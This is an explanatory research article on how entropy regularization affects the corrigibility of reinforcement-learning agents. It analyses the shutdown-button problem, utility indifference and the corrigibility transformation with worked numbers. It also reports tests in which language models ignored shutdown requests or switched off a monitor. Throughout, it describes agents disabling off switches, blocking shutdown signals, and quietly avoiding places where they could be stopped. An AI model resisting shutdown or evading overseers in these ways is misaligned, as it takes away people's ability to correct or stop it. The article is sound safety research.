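# Does entropy regularization make reinforcement learning agents more or less corrigible?

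## What entropy regularization and corrigibility mean

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect reward. Entropy regularization is a family of changes to this training that favor random action. They reward the agent for keeping its choices unpredictable, or penalize it for departing from a reference policy. Corrigibility is a safety property of agents that accept correction from the people responsible for them, including being shut down.

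Entropy regularization could make an agent more or less corrigible, because randomness weakens the pursuit of any goal. It makes an agent less reliable at disabling its off switch if its reward gives it a reason to do so, but also less reliable at deferring to people if training has taught it to defer. Some forms of entropy regularization also change which situations the agent plans to reach. They favor situations where the agent still has choices to randomize, and it has none once it is shut down.

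Deployed models already sometimes fail to stop when asked. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded work sessions and gave the sessions to seven language models, along with a tool for checking that a request came from the operator. Across 63,000 tests, models failed to obey between 0% and 11.7% of requests, depending on the model and the kind of task. Developers commonly train language models with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is one form of entropy regularization. The tests did not vary that penalty, so we can't infer its effect from them.

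### Policies, returns and entropy

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in a state s, the agent takes an action a and receives a reward r, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The agent's policy, written π(a|s), is the probability it gives to each action in each state.

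The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment on, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the agent's expected return if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. When the agent can observe the full state, some deterministic policy always achieves this maximum, so the agent needs randomness only to explore during training.

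Entropy measures how spread out a policy's choices are in a given state:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

With natural logarithms, a policy that always takes the same action has entropy 0. A policy that splits 90/10 between two actions has entropy 0.33, and an even split has entropy log 2, or 0.69. Four equally likely actions give log 4, or 1.39, so the maximum entropy rises with the number of available actions.

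### The regularized objective

Entropy regularization in its fullest form adds the entropy at every step to the reward at that step. The agent then maximizes

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( rₜ + τ H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

The temperature τ is the price of randomness in units of reward (many papers write α or β). Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, give the solution, which for a finite list of actions reads:

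π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s,a)/τ)

V(s) = τ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/τ)

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

The first line is the softmax policy, which gives every action some probability and better actions exponentially more. The second line is the soft value of a state, which counts the reward and entropy the agent can expect from there. In the third line, the Q-value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted soft value of the next state s′, so Q includes future entropy.

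The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from one distribution π to another, π₀, is Σₐ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)). It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. For fixed Q-values, the expected Q-value plus τ times the entropy equals V(s) minus τ times the KL divergence from π to the softmax policy. The agent therefore maximizes this sum by adopting the softmax policy, and the maximum is V(s).

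If two actions have Q-values 1 and 0, the agent picks the better one 98% of the time at τ = 0.25, 73% at τ = 1 and 52% at τ = 10. The soft value rises from 1.00 to 1.31 to 7.44, and nearly all of the last figure comes from the entropy bonus. As τ goes to zero, V(s) approaches the largest Q-value, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The policy depends on the gap between Q-values divided by τ, so doubling every reward has the same effect on it as halving the temperature, and a temperature is hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards.

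The other common form replaces the entropy bonus with a KL penalty: at each step the agent pays τ times the KL divergence from its policy to a reference policy π₀. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, derive the corresponding solution:

π(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/τ)

The agent's action probabilities now start from the reference policy's and shift toward actions with higher Q-values. Suppose the reference policy gives an action a 1% probability, and that action has a Q-value 1 higher than its only alternative. Its probability rises to 2.7% at τ = 1 and to 99.6% at τ = 0.1. An action that the reference policy never takes keeps a probability of zero, whatever its Q-value.

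If the reference policy is uniform over the |A| available actions, the KL divergence is log|A| − H(π). Subtracting τ times this divergence from the reward is the same as adding the entropy bonus τH(π) and subtracting τ log|A| at every step. The constant τ log|A| does not depend on the action, so it doesn't affect a single isolated choice. But it adds up over time, so it can change behavior when the agent's actions determine when an episode ends, as Schulman and colleagues saw on Atari games.

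### Entropy in the return or only in the update

The term "entropy regularization" covers two methods that differ in whether the agent plans for future entropy. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) calls them an entropy reward and an entropy cost. An entropy reward is part of the return, as in the objective above, so the agent plans to reach states where it can act randomly. An entropy cost applies only when the algorithm updates the policy. It pushes the action probabilities in the current state closer to equal but doesn't change the estimated return.

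A small example shows the difference between an entropy reward and an entropy cost. An agent chooses between two doors. One leads to a corridor with a single possible action, and the other leads to a hall with four equally good actions. Neither room gives any reward, each lasts one step, and there is no discounting. Under an entropy reward, the hall has soft value τ log 4 and the corridor has soft value 0, so the agent's softmax policy favors the hall by four to one at any temperature. The entropy reward therefore creates a preference about the future that the task itself does not. Under an entropy cost, both doors have a Q-value of zero, so the agent picks each half the time.

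Haarnoja and colleagues' soft Q-learning uses an entropy reward. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) introduced another method that does, now the best known. A3C, its synchronous version A2C, MPO, and the usual form of PPO (proximal policy optimization) use an entropy cost. Schulman and colleagues call the entropy cost "naive" because it ignores how present actions affect later entropy, and they call the entropy reward "proper". When they compared the two in A2C on Atari, the proper version scored the same or possibly somewhat better, but game scores don't measure how an agent responds to being switched off.

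The KL penalty in language-model training can likewise go in the reward or in the loss. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comedy of Estimators* that reinforcement learning from human feedback with PPO adds the penalty to the reward, while GRPO, a method popular for training reasoning models, adds it directly to the loss. When the penalty is in the reward, it becomes part of the return, so the update for an early word can account for the divergence that follows it. When the penalty is in the loss, the usual implementation omits that delayed effect. The algorithm's name alone is not enough to tell where a regularizer goes, because PPO typically puts an entropy bonus in the loss but, in language-model training, puts the KL penalty in the reward.

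The effect of a KL penalty also depends on how the KL divergence is estimated. Shah and colleagues show that one common estimator, when placed in the loss, has a gradient that averages to zero if the model trains on its own fresh samples. The penalty then does not, on average, pull the model toward the reference.

### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it "tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction". They ask for at least four things. The agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other agents.

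Their test case is an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should have no incentive to prevent a press and none to cause one, should build only agents that also obey shutdown commands, and should otherwise do its job. The difficulty shows up in simple arithmetic. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to the agent, shutting down after a press is worth c, and the programmers press the button half the time. The agent can leave the button alone. It can also cut the chance of a press to 10%, or raise it to 90%, and either kind of tampering takes 1 off the value of normal operation. The expected values are:

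- Leave: 5 + 0.5c
- Prevent: 8.1 + 0.1c
- Cause: 0.9 + 0.9c

The agent does best by preventing a press when c is below 7.75 and by causing one when c is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove that such thresholds exist in general. They then consider setting c equal to the value of normal operation, here 10, so that the agent is indifferent between the two outcomes and gains nothing by influencing which one occurs.

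Indifference alone does not make an agent corrigible. Carey and Everitt (2023) point out in *Human Control* that an indifferent agent may have no incentive to preserve shutdown equipment that it uses only during shutdown, or to avoid building other agents that resist correction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows more broadly that no single reward function whose discounted sum the agent maximizes can satisfy all five of the Soares criteria across a class of environments with an off action and a way for the agent to tamper with its reward. An entropy term depends on the policy as well as on the state and action, so the theorem as stated does not cover the regularized objective, but this is far from showing that entropy regularization makes an agent corrigible.

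In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) narrows the task to three conditions: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues goals competently. The last condition rules out an agent too random to do anything. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) drops the ban on causing shutdown, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe arguably ought to encourage it. That is a fair point about catastrophes, but the ban is useful in ordinary operation because, as Soares and colleagues worry, an agent that gains from shutdown might do deliberate harm to get its button pressed. An entropy term can make an agent more likely to prevent shutdown or more likely to cause it, so this report counts both as failures.

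Shutdown is one of three kinds of oversight event, and they touch different parts of the mathematics:

- A shutdown ends the episode, and with it all further reward and entropy.
- An override replaces the agent's chosen action while the episode goes on, as when a supervisor takes the wheel of a self-driving car in training. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, model this as a gap between the action the policy selects and the action that reaches the environment. A learning algorithm is safely interruptible if overrides during training leave no mark on the policy it finally learns.
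- Retraining changes the policy itself. An agent that evaluates the change by its current goals has a reason to resist, because its successor will pursue those goals less well.

An agent can avoid any of these events, seek it or be indifferent to it. Designers can easily make an agent seek one by accident. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an example from Martin and colleagues (2016) in which every reward is negative except for a zero at shutdown, so an optimal agent that knows its environment goes straight to shutdown.

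### Acting randomly without being indifferent

Thornley calls an agent shutdown-averse if it would deterministically choose to prevent a press of the shutdown button, and shutdown-seeking if it would deterministically choose to cause one. He also assumes that an agent never takes an action it disprefers. A softmax agent with a temperature above zero has some chance of taking each available action, so the definitions, taken literally, classify it as neither averse nor seeking, however large the gap between its Q-values.

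The button example shows what this hides. Treat the three expected values as Q-values and let the agent choose by softmax:

| Value of shutting down (c) | Temperature | Leave | Prevent | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 18% | 81% | 1% |
| 4 | 20 | 34% | 36% | 30% |
| 10 | 1 | 43% | 18% | 39% |
| 10 | 20 | 34% | 32% | 34% |

At a temperature of 20, the two agents are almost impossible to tell apart from their behavior. But the agent with c = 4 still values preventing a press 1.5 more than leaving the button alone, and it goes back to preventing presses if the temperature is lowered or the rewards are scaled up. The agent with c = 10 is indifferent to whether anyone presses the button, and at low temperatures it leaves the button alone. At a temperature of 1, it still tampers 57% of the time, because tampering loses it little reward relative to the temperature.

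An agent's Q-values represent its preference about an oversight event, and its observed behavior mixes that preference with noise. The noise can stop an agent from being corrigible even if the agent has no preference against oversight. Carey and Everitt define obedience as shutting down with probability exactly 1 upon request. A softmax agent that has another action available after the request cannot meet that standard, though it can come close if the temperature is low and shutting down has the higher value.

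Tests on language models have the same ambiguity. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, Biyani and colleagues found that 52% of the responses that failed to comply gave no justification, while 12% put the task ahead of the request. They caution that even a stated reason does not establish the motive. Repeating such tests at several sampling temperatures would help to distinguish a stable tendency to carry on from an occasional chance result of sampling.

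## How a more random choice changes the odds of disabling an off switch

Consider an agent with a single decision to make: it can disable its off switch or leave it alone. Let Δ be the return it expects from disabling the switch minus the return it expects from leaving it alone. Δ is positive if the agent earns more by staying on, and negative if its training makes interference costly. With two options, the softmax policy disables the switch with probability

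p = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/τ))

| Gap in favor of disabling (Δ) | τ = 1 | τ = 4 | τ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 73% | 52.5% |
| −4 | 1.8% | 27% | 47.5% |

Entropy moves both agents toward a 50% chance of disabling the switch. These calculations hold Δ fixed as the temperature rises, but in a trained agent Δ may change too. For instance, an agent that acts more randomly earns less reward later, so staying on may be worth less to it.

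A developer may not know the sign of Δ. Suppose one training run in ten produces an agent with Δ = 4, and the other nine produce agents with Δ = −4. The average chance of disabling the switch rises from 11% at τ = 1 to 48% at τ = 40. If the proportions are reversed, the average falls from 89% to 52%. With equal and opposite gaps, extra randomness lowers the average risk only if most runs go wrong. A developer who thinks training usually works therefore has a reason to keep the temperature low.

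### How many actions disable the switch

The limit of one half comes from having only two actions. Suppose that m of the agent's actions disable the switch and n leave it alone, with equal Q-values within each group. Then

p = m / (m + n exp(−Δ/τ))

and at high temperatures p approaches m/(m + n), the share of actions that disable the switch.

| Actions that disable the switch | Δ | τ = 1 | τ = 4 | τ = 40 |
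|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 4 | 86% | 23% | 11% |
| 1 of 10 | −4 | 0.2% | 3.9% | 9.1% |
| 9 of 10 | 4 | 99.8% | 96% | 91% |
| 9 of 10 | −4 | 14% | 77% | 89% |

A very random agent will usually leave the switch alone if only one particular action can damage it, but will usually break it if the switch hangs on a cable that most of a robot's movements would snag, even though breaking it lowers the agent's reward. The probability of disabling the switch also depends on how the designer divides up the action list. Listing one action twice under two names raises its total probability without changing anything in the world. As a KL penalty gets stronger, the agent's rate of disabling the switch approaches the reference policy's rate, however many actions there are.

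Randomness does more to disrupt sabotage that takes several steps. Suppose an agent must take five correct actions in a row to disable the switch, and any mistake ends the attempt. At each step it has ten options, and the correct one has a Q-value 4 higher than the rest. The agent succeeds 47% of the time at τ = 1 and 0.07% of the time at τ = 4. But randomness would reduce the odds of a safe stop just as much if the agent had to take five such steps to shut down a machine safely. And an agent that can start again after a mistake is more likely to succeed eventually.

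### Repeated chances and finite tests

Disabling a switch can be irreversible, so the risk accumulates over repeated decisions. If an agent disables its switch with probability p at each of N independent decisions, the probability that it does so at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At temperature τ = 1, the agent with Δ = −4 disables its switch in only 1.8% of decisions, but the probability that it does so at least once in 100 decisions is 84%. Halving the temperature to 0.5 reduces this 100-decision probability to 3.3%.

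Repetition also undoes most of the benefit of randomness in an agent that gains from disabling its switch. At τ = 40, the agent with Δ = 4 disables its switch 52.5% of the time in a single decision and 99.9% of the time if it has ten chances, so the high temperature only slightly delays the disabling. The agent with Δ = −4 disables its switch 99.8% of the time over ten chances.

Repetition can sometimes help overseers too, because shutdown can also be irreversible. If an agent refuses 98.2% of shutdown requests and the overseers can ask 100 times, it has an 84% chance of complying at least once. This works only if the refusals are independent and the agent does not use the time between requests to block later ones.

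To keep the total risk over N decisions below ε, a compliant agent with two actions needs a gap of roughly τ log(N/ε) in favor of leaving the switch alone, where τ is the temperature. For a 1% total risk, the gap must be about 9τ over 100 decisions and about 18τ over a million. Because the required gap grows slowly with the number of decisions, a designer who can set it directly can keep the total risk fairly low even when the agent has many chances to disable the switch.

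A typical number of tests can easily miss failure rates that matter. An agent that fails 1.8% of the time has a 40% chance of passing 50 independent tests without a failure, and it takes about 165 tests to have a 95% chance of catching one. At 95% confidence, n tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3/n. If the true rate is one in a million, the agent has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a million decisions after deployment, and testers would need about three million trials to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure beforehand.

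The test temperature matters as much as the number of tests. At temperature zero an agent always takes its best action, so the agent with Δ = −4 would pass every test and then disable the switch 1.8% of the time in deployment at τ = 1. Testing above the deployment temperature is more informative. The logarithm of the odds of disabling is Δ/τ, so an agent that disables the switch in 27% of tests at τ = 4 has Δ = −4 and would disable it 1.8% of the time at τ = 1. This extrapolation assumes that the agent chooses by softmax and that its Q-values stay the same when the temperature changes.

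A sampled policy can rarely guarantee obedience, so *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* counts a language-model policy as safe even if it has a small chance of failing to shut down. The paper also proves that if all agents within ε of the best possible return reach a shutdown state in fewer than N steps on average, then in a sufficiently similar environment, agents within ε/2 of the best return do so in fewer than N + 1 steps. The exception is an agent that "plays dead" by moving to a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave.

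An agent that maximizes reward plus entropy meets the near-optimality condition if its temperature τ is low enough. Its entropy bonus is at most τ log|A| per step, so its return falls short of the best possible by at most τ log|A|/(1 − γ). With four actions, γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.14. A small amount of entropy is therefore compatible with this kind of guarantee. The guarantee concerns how long an agent takes to shut down, so the agent can still resist for a while first.

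### Utility indifference

Some proposals for corrigible agents deliberately make Δ zero or close to it. One is utility indifference, which compensates the agent for the reward it loses by shutting down. The button example with c = 10 uses this approach.

How the compensation is calculated affects whether the agent prefers to avoid the button. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version that gives the agent the reward it expects at the moment it reaches the button. Suppose a route past the button is worth 8 and a detour around it is worth 10. The compensation is then 8, and the agent still prefers the detour by 2. Giving the agent the reward it would have received by avoiding shutdown altogether removes this difference. But small side benefits can bring it back, since the agent might find another use for the parts of the shutdown button.

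If the button's parts are worth 0.1, an agent that always maximizes return dismantles the button every time, while a two-action softmax agent at τ = 1 does so 52.5% of the time. If dismantling instead lowers return by 0.1, the maximizer never does it and the softmax agent does it 47.5% of the time. Entropy makes the outcome less sensitive to small errors in the compensation by keeping the probability of dismantling near 50% whichever way the error goes. Indifference works well in a maximizer if interference lowers return slightly, but in a softmax agent the reduction must be several times the temperature.

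Getting an agent to obey a shutdown request is easier than keeping it from interfering with the button beforehand. In the version that Carey and Everitt analyze, the agent loses an amount k if it fails to shut down when told to. The designer can make k large, and k = 10τ would give 99.995% obedience in a two-action choice. The agent's earlier choice about whether to interfere with the button carries no such penalty, and indifference deliberately sets the gap between those two options to zero. Carey and Everitt's proof that the method works also assumes that an indifferent agent keeps the human vigilant and able to shut it down, and that the agent loses nothing by being cautious.

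*Absolutist AI* (2023) calls balancing this indifference near-impossible and proposes absolute duties instead. The agent may prefer that nobody presses the button, but it has a duty not to interfere and a duty to comply. The effect of entropy on such an agent depends on how its designers implement the duty not to interfere. If they remove interference from the available actions, its probability is zero at any temperature. If they penalize it instead, the penalty contributes to Δ and the softmax formula still applies. *Absolutist AI* also concedes that the agent would have a motive to look for loopholes in its duties.

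### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, sets out a way to turn almost any goal into one that accepts updates, where an update can be a change of goal or a shutdown. It adds a small margin in favor of accepting. The construction has three steps:

1. Let the agent reject updates at no cost. Every action now comes in two versions, one that rejects any update sent during that step and one that accepts it.
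2. For each action, estimate the return under the original goal if the agent rejects updates. Pay that amount as an immediate reward for either version, and set the discount factor to zero so that the agent cares only about this payment.
3. Add a bonus δ, greater than zero, for choosing the version that accepts.

The agent can reject updates without losing reward, so its original goal gives it no reason to sacrifice reward to block them another way. The accepting and rejecting versions of an action earn the same reward under that goal, so the bonus breaks the tie in favor of accepting. The agent receives the bonus whether or not an update arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one.

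Suppose the agent's work is worth 10, unplugging the update channel costs 1, and an accepted update would leave the original goal with nothing. An update is on its way, and δ = 0.1:

| Action | Value under the original goal | Value after the transformation | Softmax probability at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work, reject updates | 10 | 10 | 35% |
| Work, accept updates | 0 | 10.1 | 38% |
| Unplug, reject updates | 9 | 9 | 13% |
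| Unplug, accept updates | 9 | 9.1 | 14% |

The best option is to work and reject updates under the original goal, but to work and accept them under the transformed goal. Hudson proves that the best action under the transformed goal never depends on whether an update would take effect. The agent also performs as well as before until an update arrives, as long as the environment does not respond to the agent's goal and the original goal does not reward blocking updates for its own sake.

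The theorem concerns optimal actions, for which any positive δ is enough. For a softmax agent the size of δ matters. At τ = 1, a bonus of 0.1 gives only 52.5% acceptance, and 99% acceptance needs a bonus of 4.6 times the temperature. Raising δ easily fixes this, since the agent still gains nothing by provoking updates, but it doesn't reduce unplugging. With δ = 5 the agent accepts updates 99.3% of the time and still unplugs the channel 27% of the time, because the gap between working and unplugging is still 1. Hudson notes that the transformed goal does not discourage interference that loses the agent nothing, so developers must attach a penalty to disrupting the channel. With a softmax agent they must make the penalty large compared with the temperature, or lower the temperature.

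Hudson tested the method in two gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of tiles. In the shutdown experiment, the agent earned a reward of 32 for reaching a goal. On the way it crossed two tiles that each triggered a shutdown 90% of the time, one through a proper channel and one through an improper one. It could disable either tile by pushing a button, and it could also refuse a proper shutdown. Hudson compared an agent using the transformation (δ = 8) with a standard agent, two agents that received an extra reward for being shut down properly (2 for one and 128 for the other), and an agent that could not refuse.

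Over 64 training runs, the transformed agent accepted a proper shutdown 89% of the time when both tiles were active and 92% when only the proper one was, about as often as the tile sent a signal. The other agents did so less than 10% of the time. The agent that could not refuse a shutdown therefore had a reason to prevent one, and it learned to disable the proper tile in 62.5% and 80% of runs.

In the fruit-picking experiment, the agent earned 1 for each fruit, ripe or unripe. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update to a policy that picked only ripe fruit. With δ = 2, the transformed agent accepted an update in 95% to 98% of test runs, depending on how much fruit there was. The standard agent did so in about 5%. An agent with a reward of 64 for being updated accepted an update in 96% of runs when fruit was plentiful, but only 74% when it was scarce. In a separate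 test, three language models switched off a monitor in 33% to 100% of tasks. A prompt describing the same idea reduced this to at most 3%.

These results are good for the incentive, but they don't measure how well it works when the agent chooses more randomly. The bonuses were large, and Hudson evaluated the shutdown experiment at temperature 0, where the agent always takes its most probable action. For an ideal softmax agent, δ = 8 would give 99.97% acceptance at τ = 1 and 73% at τ = 8. Running the same trained agents at several temperatures would be an easy way to measure how far they depart from these rates.

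### Power-seeking theorems for agents that do not optimize

So far the value of Δ has been assumed, but researchers have tried to prove which sign it usually has. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and shows that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Shutdown closes nearly all options, so by this count most reward functions favor avoiding it.

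That result covers only agents that act optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a similar result for agents that choose more randomly among outcomes, including "Boltzmann-rational" agents, which apply the softmax rule to outcomes. Let A be a set of outcomes, such as being shut down, and let B be the outcomes that require staying on. The theorem requires that B contain n copies of A, meaning that n different swaps of outcomes each carry A into B without changing the other copies or the overall list of outcomes. Of all the ways to reassign a utility function's values among the outcomes, those that make the agent favor B over A then outnumber those that make it favor A over B by at least n to one. This holds for any utility function and any temperature above zero.

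Their main example is Pac-Man, who can die to a ghost, eat an apple or eat a cherry. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. At a temperature of 1, survival is at least 99.3% likely under four of the assignments and 0.7% likely under the two that give death the highest utility. Extending the calculation to higher temperatures shows that randomness over outcomes strengthens the tendency to favor survival. Above a temperature of about 10.4, all six assignments favor it. At 40, Pac-Man survives 62% of the time even when death has the highest utility, because he stays alive in two of the three outcomes.

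The theorem also covers agents that pick at random among outcomes above a threshold, agents that take the best of a few random draws, and agents that minimize utility. Changing the utilities of any of these agents can redirect it from one outcome to another. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that always makes the same choice, whatever its utilities.

The theorem counts possible utility functions, which does not by itself show how likely a real agent is to resist shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that we learn little about a trained agent by reassigning its values, because training does not assign values at random. He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the same counting, most reward functions would now favor entering Dreamland, so if the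 counting is right, adding Dreamland would easily fix the problem. But if a capable agent would see that Dreamland amounts to shutdown and value its states alike, the number of states was never a good guide to its behavior.

This is a strong objection to reading the count as a forecast for agents that maximize utility. It is weaker for an agent that chooses among outcomes by softmax, because the number of outcomes directly affects its behavior. With two outcomes that involve staying on and one shutdown outcome, all equally valuable, such an agent shuts down a third of the time. Splitting the shutdown outcome into ten equally valuable ones raises that to 83%.

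In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to account for training. They assume the agent picks its goal at random from all the goals that fit its behavior in training, and then faces a choice about shutdown in an unfamiliar situation. If the agent could reach n states that it can revisit often enough, at least n/(n + 1) of those goals lead it to avoid shutdown. It collects the reward at such a state repeatedly, but the reward for shutdown only once. The proof assumes nonnegative rewards, a high discount factor and a new situation from which the agent cannot return to any state it saw in training. It also assumes an optimal policy, so it does not extend directly to softmax agents.

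*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it predicts much. One often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. Tarsney thinks the prediction is stronger for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. The theorems therefore give some reason to expect Δ to be positive in an agent whose goals nobody has shaped, but much weaker reason to expect this in an agent trained to accept shutdown.

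Turner and Tadepalli's result also depends on the agent choosing among outcomes, whereas entropy regularization randomizes single actions. They point out that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a random destination. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts with five possible moves. If every move except climbing down a ladder were fatal, a player choosing moves at random would die 80% of the time. A player choosing at random among the situations it could reach much later would nearly always climb down, because almost all of those situations require surviving the first move. An entropy cost pushes an agent toward random moves, so the theorem does not describe its effect. An entropy reward brings an agent closer to choosing among outcomes, because the agent plans for the choices it will have later.

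## How an entropy reward can make an agent avoid shutdown

An entropy reward makes an agent value the choices it will have later, and a shutdown leaves it with none. This gives the agent a reason to keep running even if its task does not. In several experiments, agents prolonged their episodes for this reason. Those episodes ended when the agent died, fell or finished its task, never when an overseer gave a command, but all of these endings are mathematically the same.

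### An agent with no task

Suppose an agent has no task, so every reward is zero. At each step it has four actions, and all of them keep it running. The temperature is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.99. The value of running follows in three steps:

1. No action earns more than another, so the agent picks each a quarter of the time. Its entropy is log 4, or 1.39, and its entropy reward is 0.1 × 1.39 = 0.139.
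2. It collects the same amount at every later step, discounted by 0.99 for each step of delay. The total is 0.139/(1 − 0.99), or 13.9.
3. A shutdown ends the episode. The agent takes no more actions and collects no more entropy, so shutdown is worth 0.

Now suppose a shutdown signal is on its way, and the agent can block it or let it through. Blocking returns the agent to ordinary running one step later, so it has a Q-value of 0.99 × 13.9, or 13.7. Letting the signal through has a Q-value of 0. The gap is 137 times the temperature, so a softmax agent almost never lets the signal through. The result depends heavily on how far ahead the agent looks:

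| Discount factor | Value of running | Chance of letting the shutdown through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 1.39 | 0.0004% |
| 0.99 | 13.9 | less than 1 in 10⁵⁹ |

Hudson's corrigibility transformation sets the discount factor to zero, so adding an entropy reward to the transformed goal would not create this incentive.

The probabilities in the table are the same at every temperature. The entropy reward makes the value of running proportional to the temperature, so the gap in value between running and being shut down grows as fast as the noise does. At a discount factor of 0.99, the gap is always 137 times the temperature. The earlier calculations about disabling an off switch held the gap fixed, so a high temperature pushed the agent's chance of disabling it toward 50%.

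If the agent has a task, a higher temperature can reverse its preference from shutting down to blocking shutdown. Suppose the agent receives a penalty of 0.2 for every step it runs, as in a task that it should finish quickly. Without an entropy reward, it would prefer to shut down. At a temperature of 0.1, the entropy reward of 0.139 per step is smaller than the penalty, so the agent lets the shutdown through. At a temperature of 0.2, the entropy reward is 0.277 per step, which exceeds the penalty. Blocking is then worth 7.6 more than shutting down, and the agent blocks the signal almost every time.

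The entropy reward also complicates utility indifference, because the designer has to compensate the agent for lost entropy as well as lost reward. In the example without a task, the right compensation for shutting down is 13.7. But soft actor-critic (SAC) usually lowers the temperature during training, and at a temperature of 0.05, blocking the shutdown is worth 6.9. If the compensation stays at 13.7, the agent gains 6.9 by causing a shutdown.

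### Keeping away from the switch

An entropy reward can also make an agent avoid places where shutdown is merely possible. Suppose an agent has four moves, and one of them always hits an off switch in the room where it works. The agent almost never makes that move, so it has only three usable moves, and the value of continuing to run falls from 13.9 to 11.0. It therefore strongly prefers to work in a room without a switch.

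Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, studied this kind of avoidance as a way to make robots safer. They consider failure states that an agent must never enter, such as the bottom of a cliff. Near the edge, some actions lead to failure, so a safe policy has fewer actions to randomize over. In their simulated cliff world, the agent's most likely path moved farther from the edge as the temperature rose, even though the agent took longer to reach its target. They add that ending the episode at a failure adds a further penalty, because the agent can't collect entropy afterwards.

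An entropy reward can make an agent avoid whatever ends its episode, which is useful if the ending is a fall from a cliff. If the ending is a shutdown, the same mechanism would keep the agent away from off switches and from people who can stop it. Overseers might easily miss this avoidance, since the agent need not disable anything.

### Why a KL penalty has a different effect

If a KL penalty toward a uniform reference policy replaces the entropy reward, the agent without a task still picks each action a quarter of the time. This matches the reference policy exactly, so the penalty is 0. Running and shutdown are then both worth 0, so the agent lets the shutdown signal through half the time.

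Grytskyy, Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote (2023) give a general way to see the difference between a KL penalty and an entropy reward in *A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized reward maximization*. A KL penalty is equivalent to an entropy reward with the task reward changed from r to r + τ log π₀(a|s). For a uniform reference, this change is the constant penalty of τ log|A| from earlier, here 0.139 per step, which exactly cancels the entropy reward of a fully random agent.

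An agent with a task usually departs from the reference, and then it pays. Suppose one of the four actions earns 0.2 and the others earn nothing. At a temperature of 0.1, an agent with an entropy reward and an agent with a KL penalty both take the rewarded action 71% of the time. They do the same work, but running has a different value for each:

| What the agent counts | Amount per step | Value of running |
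|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 0.142 | 14.2 |
| Task reward plus entropy reward | 0.234 | 23.4 |
| Task reward minus KL penalty | 0.095 | 9.5 |

If the designer gave a reward of 12 for shutting down, the agent with the entropy reward would block the shutdown and the agent with the KL penalty would allow it. A developer who watched the agents only while they were working could not tell them apart.

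The KL penalty makes running less attractive, but the agent can always avoid the penalty by copying the reference policy. Running is therefore worth at least as much to the agent as the task reward that the reference policy would earn. A later section covers the non-uniform reference policies used in language-model training.

### Reward inflation

Yu and colleagues encountered the survival incentive as a practical problem in training. They call it "reward inflation" because the entropy reward adds to the reward at every step, but only until the episode ends. Their simplest example is SimpleChain, a row of five nodes where the agent starts at the left end and can move left or right. It loses 0.05 at each step until it reaches the right end, where the episode stops, so the best policy is to move right at every step.

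The agent's action is a number between −1 and 1, and only numbers of 0.8 or more move it to the right. Choosing uniformly from the whole range gives an entropy of log 2, which adds about 0.14 to the reward at each step when the temperature is 0.2. So at the start of training, each step brings a net gain of about 0.09 instead of a loss of 0.05. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Yu and colleagues used, wandering forever would bring a total discounted reward of about 8.9, while finishing brings 0.

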